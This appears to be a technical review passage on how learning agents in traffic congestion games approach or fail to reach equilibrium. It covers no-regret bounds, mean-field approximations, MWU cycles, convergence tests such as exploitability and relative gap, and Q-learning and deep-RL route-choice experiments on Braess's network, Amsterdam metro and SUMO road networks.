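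Agents can be close to a Nash equilibrium without each settling on one link. Once the expected loads are equal, the links' costs differ by (2/N)|p − ½| for an agent that takes A with probability p. Always taking the lower-cost link would save that agent at most 1/(8N), which is 0.000125 for 1,000 agents. Exploitability can therefore be tiny while the strategies are far from any pure equilibrium.

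Sorting helps by removing random variation in the number of agents on each link. With 1,000 coin-tossing agents, that number has a standard deviation of about 16. This variation has little effect on average costs. Chotibut and colleagues calculate that the average cost under coin-tossing is 1 + 1/N times that of an equal split, or only 0.1% more for 1,000 agents.

### Vanishing regret in a finite population

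As agents get smaller, the equilibria of their games can converge to a Wardrop equilibrium even if learning agents never reach those equilibria. If the agents' regret vanishes, though, the argument for treating them as a continuum needs only one correction.

A negligible driver who tries another path would find the delays that are already there. An agent of weight w would add to them. If a path has at most κ links and slopes are at most s, the path would cost the agent at most κsw more than it currently costs. Applying the tangent inequality to the loads that actually occur then gives

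average gap in the Beckmann potential ≤ r + κswd,

where r is the agents' regret per round, weighted by their sizes and added up.

For N equal agents on the two links, with loads measured as shares of the total, the correction is 1/N and the gap is the squared difference between A's share and ½. If regret vanishes, the root-mean-square difference is eventually at most 1/√N, or about 3% for 1,000 agents. This bound holds for any mixture of no-regret rules, with no time limit. For two agents, the correction is ½ but the gap can never exceed ¼, so the bound does not rule out any split. This is consistent with the zero-regret cycle in which the two agents keep meeting on the same link.

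### Following the continuum for a limited time

Many plausible rules for switching routes have no regret guarantee, but a large population that uses them may still follow a differential equation. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, uses commuters on a road network as an example. Each of N agents reconsiders its route at random times. Let ρᵢⱼ be the rate at which an agent on path i switches to path j, which may depend on current costs and on how many agents use each path. The share xᵢ on path i then changes at an expected rate of

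Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

the flow of agents joining the path minus the flow leaving it. Sandholm calls the resulting equation the mean dynamic. For the drivers described earlier who copy faster ones, it is the replicator equation.

The approximation works because one agent's switch changes a share by only 1/N. Over a short period, many agents reconsider under almost the same conditions, and the randomness in their choices largely averages out. Sandholm credits the basic theorem to Thomas Kurtz (1970). As N grows, the probability that the population stays close to the solution of the equation throughout any fixed length of time tends to 1.

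Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, made this more precise for agents who reconsider one at a time. For large enough N, the probability that any share departs from the solution by ε or more during the period is at most

2m·exp(−cε²N),

where m is the number of shares that can vary independently and c is a positive constant that does not depend on N. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many agents for the same bound. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (2023) gives a simpler proof of this kind of approximation. *Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games* (2025) extends the approach to games in which each player also has a state of its own that changes with its actions.

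If the equation brings a continuum near a Wardrop equilibrium by time T, a large finite population will probably be near it at time T too. Sandholm points out that the approximation can't hold forever if every switch always has some chance of happening, because the population will then visit every possible state infinitely often, including the one in which everyone takes the same link. But Benaïm and Weibull show that once the population is near a state that attracts all nearby solutions, it stays there for a time that grows exponentially with N.

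When drivers learn by imitation, a finite population can depart permanently from the continuum's behavior. Suppose a driver who reconsiders draws an acceptable travel time at random between 0 and 1. If the driver's own link is slower than that, the driver copies someone picked at random from the whole population. On the two links with delays of load/N, a continuum approaches the equal split from any start that uses both links. A finite population fluctuates near the equal split, but eventually everyone happens to be on one link, and then nobody is left on the other to copy. Starting from an equal split, ten drivers get stuck after reconsidering about 270 times each on average, and twenty drivers after about 118,000 times each. With as many drivers as a city has, getting stuck would take too long to matter.

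### Large populations can also overshoot

The online text *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* adds the condition that agents must have a low probability of revising at any given moment. If everyone revises at once and by a large amount, the mean dynamic no longer describes the population, even if N is very large.

Chotibut and colleagues show what happens instead when N unsplittable agents all use MWU, start with the same probabilities and learn the exact expected costs. If each agent takes A with probability x and A's delay is α times its load, an agent's expected delay there is α(1 + (N − 1)x). With a slope of β on link B, the update is the same equation as for a continuum, with

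a = (N − 1)(α + β)η.

The only other requirement is that each slope is less than N times the other, so that an equilibrium exists in which all agents randomise in the same way. Identical links then lead to two-day cycles, and different links lead to chaos, at the same values of a as in a continuum. When both links cost load/N, the threshold a = 8 corresponds to a step size of 8 for two agents and about 4 for 1,000 agents. If costs equal the load, the largest stable step size is 4/(N − 1), which keeps shrinking as the population grows.

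Chotibut and colleagues acknowledge that identical starting probabilities are a special case, which they chose to prove a negative result. In the earlier two-agent example with a = 10, a small gap between the agents' log-odds more than doubles every round, which soon ends the cycle. With 1,000 agents and the same a, the gap takes about 560 rounds to double because the disagreement curvature is so weak. The agents may eventually settle on different links, ending the swings, but until then their average cost is about 50% higher than at equilibrium.

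## Testing whether simulated route choosers have converged

A simulation of the 1,000 agents just described could look settled or unstable, depending on whether it records average flows, daily flows or individual probabilities. A few checks that need little computation can show whether the agents have converged and, if they haven't, often why.

### Exploitability in every round

The most direct check is to compute exploitability, the largest saving any agent could make by deviating alone. This detects agents that have stopped moving without reaching an equilibrium, such as FTRL agents slowed by a long history. A falling regret curve cannot replace this check. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that play can stay chaotic even when agents achieve the best possible rate for swap regret, a stricter measure of how much an agent would have gained by replacing one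 route with another every time it used the first.

The convergence test depends on the model. An unsplittable agent adds its own weight to any link it joins, a driver in a continuum adds nothing, and a player that can split its flow should be compared with its best split. Traffic engineers usually report the relative gap. To compute it, they divide the total travel time by what the total would be if every driver had the travel time of their currently fastest route, then subtract 1. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives a gap of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ as small enough for most practical purposes.

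That threshold suits a continuum of agents, but with finitely many agents the relative gap can be positive even at equilibrium. If 1,001 unsplittable agents divide 501 to 500 between two links whose delays equal their loads, no agent can gain by switching, yet the relative gap is 0.001. The gap is 0.17 at the equilibrium between two players who can split their traffic, in the variant where link B has a constant delay of 2.

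Average travel time is a worse test. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment* that it comes closer to measuring the system optimum, the flow with the lowest total travel time, which need not be an equilibrium.

### Daily flows and alternation

The next table shows the two-day cycle that MWU produces with a step size of 0.005 when 1,000 drivers choose between two links whose delays equal their loads.

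| Day | Load on A | Load on B | Average load on A so far | Average delay minus delay on the faster link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 145 | 855 | 607 |
| 2 | 145 | 855 | 500 | 607 |
| 3 | 855 | 145 | 618 | 607 |
| 4 | 145 | 855 | 500 | 607 |
| 100 | 145 | 855 | 500 | 607 |
| 101 | 855 | 145 | 504 | 607 |

By day 101 the average load is within four drivers of the equilibrium, but the drivers' average excess delay has not fallen. A log that keeps only every tenth day would also be misleading, because it would show 145 drivers on A every time, as if traffic had settled.

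Comparing each day's flow with the flows one and two days earlier reveals alternation. Here the load on A differs by 710 from the previous day and matches the load two days earlier, the pattern expected when all agents react to the same information at once. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, proved that such alternation is the normal outcome when two players with many strategies and randomly drawn payoffs keep choosing best replies simultaneously. With 99% probability they enter a two-round cycle within about 16 rounds. If they alternate between (a, b) and (a′, b′), then (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both Nash equilibria, so the cycle would end if one player kept the same strategy for a single extra round. In simulations with three or more players, play usually reached an equilibrium instead.

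### Changing the step size, the start and the population

Repeating a run with half the step size and twice as many rounds tests for overshooting. At a step size of 0.0025, which is below the stability threshold, the drivers in the table would settle, and near equilibrium each day's deviation would be a quarter of the previous one. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) gives a two-player example in which smaller learning rates made smoothed best replies converge more steadily but more slowly. Smoothed replies always keep some randomness, so they converge to a point near a Nash equilibrium. If exploitability levels off at the same value when the step size is halved, smoothing or exploration may be the reason.

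Running the simulation from different starting points tests for several equilibria, and for a stable cycle that exists alongside a stable equilibrium. At least one run should give every agent slightly different initial route probabilities, because identical agents can appear to converge to a saddle point. Other runs should start with all agents on one route.

Running the simulation with different numbers of agents distinguishes random variation from cycles. Each agent's weight should shrink as the number grows so that total demand stays fixed, because higher demand can itself destabilise the system. If agents also randomise independently, random variation in a link's share of the traffic halves each time their number quadruples, while swings caused by overshooting stay the same size. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) checks convergence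 by tracking the largest exploitability of any agent and repeating runs with three population sizes.

### Q-learners on Braess's network

In 1968 Dietrich Braess described how a new road can lengthen everyone's journey, which is now called Braess's paradox. In the standard example, drivers choose between two routes, each made up of one link with a fixed delay of 1 and one whose delay equals the fraction of all drivers using it. Drivers divide equally, so each has a delay of 1.5. A new link with no delay then joins the two load-dependent links into a third route. This route is never slower than the other two, so everyone takes it, and everyone's delay rises to 2.

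Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated a version with two origins and 100 agents at each. Opening the new link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the lowest possible total remains 300.

The agents use Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate of the value of every route. After each trip, it moves its estimate for the route it took a fraction α of the way towards the value it just experienced. It usually picks the route with the best estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random. Each experiment has 40 runs of 10,000 rounds, and ε shrinks over the course of each run.

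Michailidis and colleagues define the price of learning at time t as

(expected total cost under the agents' current policies) / (lowest possible total cost).

The price of anarchy makes the same comparison for the worst equilibrium, and is 1.33 after the new link opens. With equal learning rates, the agents settled at a total cost between 300 and 400, so their price of learning was below 1.33. They did better than at equilibrium, so there is reason to doubt they had reached one. In the standard network with 100 drivers, an equal split between the two old routes has a price of learning of 1, but a driver who switched to the crossing would cut its delay from 1.5 to 1.01.

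The shrinking ε may explain this. Once agents stop exploring, they no longer find out when a route they abandoned has become faster, so their flows stay constant whether or not they are at equilibrium. Computing exploitability at the end, or raising ε again for a while, would detect this.

Michailidis and colleagues then gave agents from the two origins different learning rates, with an average of 0.2. At a ratio of 5 to 1, for example, the rates are about 0.33 and 0.07. After the new link opened, agents from the faster-learning origin had shorter journeys than the others, and the difference was largest at the most unequal ratios. With equal rates, the difference between the origins fluctuated around zero. The price of learning was about the same with equal and unequal rates, so it did not show which agents had gained.

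The second experiment uses a simplified Amsterdam metro, with 100 commuters from the west and 100 from the east travelling to Central station. A link's travel time doubles if all 200 use it. Here the equilibrium also has the lowest possible total travel time.

| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | West's average cost minus East's |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
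| With a possible West–Amstel link | 6,648 | 4.52 |

At equilibrium, each extension lowers the total and narrows the gap between the origins. On the first two networks, the price of learning eventually fell to 1 at every ratio of learning rates, but at extreme ratios it stayed well above 1 for thousands of rounds. With the North–South line, however, commuters from the west ended up with longer journeys than at equilibrium whenever those from the east learned faster. With the West–Amstel link, the price of learning stayed above 1 for some ratios.

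The gap between the origins' travel times is a useful test of convergence. In a continuum, equilibrium link costs are unique, so each origin's equilibrium travel time is also unique. If the gap stays away from 13.75 by more than the small error expected with 200 agents, the commuters are not at equilibrium, even if the price of learning is close to 1.

These commuters are unsplittable agents of equal weight, and Michailidis and colleagues confirm that both games have a potential. But no theorem covers the commuters' learning rule. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that Q-learning has no convergence guarantee when several agents learn at once. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a result that guarantees a smoothed, continuous-time version converges to a single point if agents explore enough. That point is a quantal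 response equilibrium, in which agents still choose worse routes some of the time. The result does not apply to agents who choose the route they estimate to be best except on occasional random trips.

### Cycles that smaller steps do not remove

In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) fixed the exploration rate ε at 0.01, so their 100 unsplittable Q-learners on the standard Braess network never stopped exploring. Over 100,000 rounds, average delay repeatedly rose slowly towards the equilibrium value of 2 and then dropped suddenly towards the optimum of 1.5.

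Comparing flows two days apart would miss such long cycles. Carissimo and colleagues calculate the period by dividing the number of rounds by the number of times average delay drops from above its long-run mean to below it, ignoring small changes. They also record the share of rounds in which delay rises, which is high when slow increases alternate with sudden drops.

Reducing the step size α from 0.7 to 0.01 made these cycles longer but did not end them. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to outdated estimates, because an agent updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken. When agents also updated their estimates for the other routes at the same rate, the cycles disappeared and travel delays stayed near the equilibrium value. So if halving the step size stretches a cycle instead of shrinking it, outdated estimates are a more likely cause than overshooting.

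The cycles benefited the agents as a group, and average delay was lowest with α around 0.6. But if everyone else used 0.6, a single agent did best by learning slowly, with α about 0.01. Michailidis and colleagues found the opposite, an advantage for fast learners. In the cycling population, an agent benefited from learning at a different speed from the rest, since a fast learner also did better than the others when everyone else was slow.

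### Automated vehicles

Several studies put learning vehicles into SUMO, a traffic simulator that models each car's movements. Every vehicle takes one whole route, so these agents are unsplittable too. They use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network turns what a vehicle observes into a choice of route. No theorem in this literature guarantees that such agents reach an equilibrium when many learn together.

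*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which 22 drivers choose between two routes, and traffic on the shorter route must give way to traffic on the longer one. The simulation has an equilibrium in which everyone takes the shorter route, with an average travel time of 53.1 seconds, and another in which everyone takes the longer route, with an average of 65.9 seconds. On two parallel links whose delays depend only on their own load and never fall as it rises, both patterns could be equilibria only if their travel times were equal. Here the right of way makes traffic on one route delay the other, so the usual potential function does not apply.

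A single learning vehicle quickly found the best route. When ten learned at once from the better equilibrium, only two of seven algorithms settled, and they needed far more than 1,000 simulated days. Both were versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. The other five kept choosing almost at random, with average travel times of 67 to 72 seconds. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learners. When started from the worse equilibrium, the two successful algorithms returned to it, so testing from a single starting point would have given incomplete results.

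*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 29 real road networks. Its experiments replaced 40% of drivers in three towns with automated vehicles and trained the vehicles for 6,000 simulated days. The table gives average travel times in minutes, with the vehicles' times taken from the best of three runs.

| Town | Human drivers beforehand | Best learning algorithm | Always the fastest route on empty roads | Random routes |
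|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

In every town, vehicles that ignored congestion did better than vehicles using any of the four learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms reward each vehicle for its own travel time, and the other two reward every vehicle for the group's travel time. A fleet using a group reward resembles one large player who divides its traffic among routes in whole vehicles, so the test for convergence is whether the fleet as a whole could do better.

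After training, the benchmark freezes the vehicles' policies for 100 test days. Steady flows in this phase are not evidence of convergence, because freezing stops the policies from changing even if they were still cycling when training ended.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) obtained better results in October with REINFORCE, a simpler method that makes choices more likely after good outcomes. In Ingolstadt, 414 of 1,035 vehicles learned for 10,000 days. Their travel times fell by 3.7% on average, while those of the human drivers rose by 1.7%. The human drivers could not respond, because the simulation fixed their route probabilities before the other vehicles began to learn. The outcome may therefore not be an equilibrium for the human drivers, even if it is one for the learning vehicles.

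Psarou and colleagues also penalised each vehicle by β times the delay it caused others, which they measured by rerunning the day without that vehicle. With β = 0.1, the increase for humans shrank to 1.1%. The vehicles' saving rose only from 3.74% to 3.79%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

At β = 1, a vehicle's penalized travel time is its own travel time plus the delay it causes, which equals total travel time minus what the total would be without that vehicle. The total without the vehicle does not depend on its route, so with everyone else's routes fixed, total travel time is an exact potential. Yet in Provins, raising β to 1 made total travel time worse. The vehicles had either stopped at a poor local minimum or not finished learning, and average travel times cannot show which. Measuring exploitability could, with relatively few extra simulations. For one day's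 routes in Ingolstadt, with four routes per vehicle, it would take 414 × 3 = 1,242, compared with the 4.14 million that the penalty required during training.

### Agents who divide traffic but aim for a Wardrop equilibrium

Wang, Duan and colleagues use one agent for each pair of origin and destination instead of one per traveller. The agent decides what proportion of the pair's traffic to send over each route. Its reward depends on its own relative gap, which is zero when all the routes it uses are equally fast and no alternative is faster. If every agent's gap is zero, the flow is a Wardrop equilibrium rather than the equilibrium of a similar model, in which large players each split their traffic to minimise their own total delay.

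On the Sioux Falls network, the trained agents' relative gap after ten steps was 95% lower than that of conventional methods. Simpler rules have convergence guarantees for the underlying problem, the convex Beckmann minimisation, but those guarantees do not extend to neural networks trained on this reward. The relative gap is at least the right measure, and anyone can compute it from the final flows without knowing how the agents learned.
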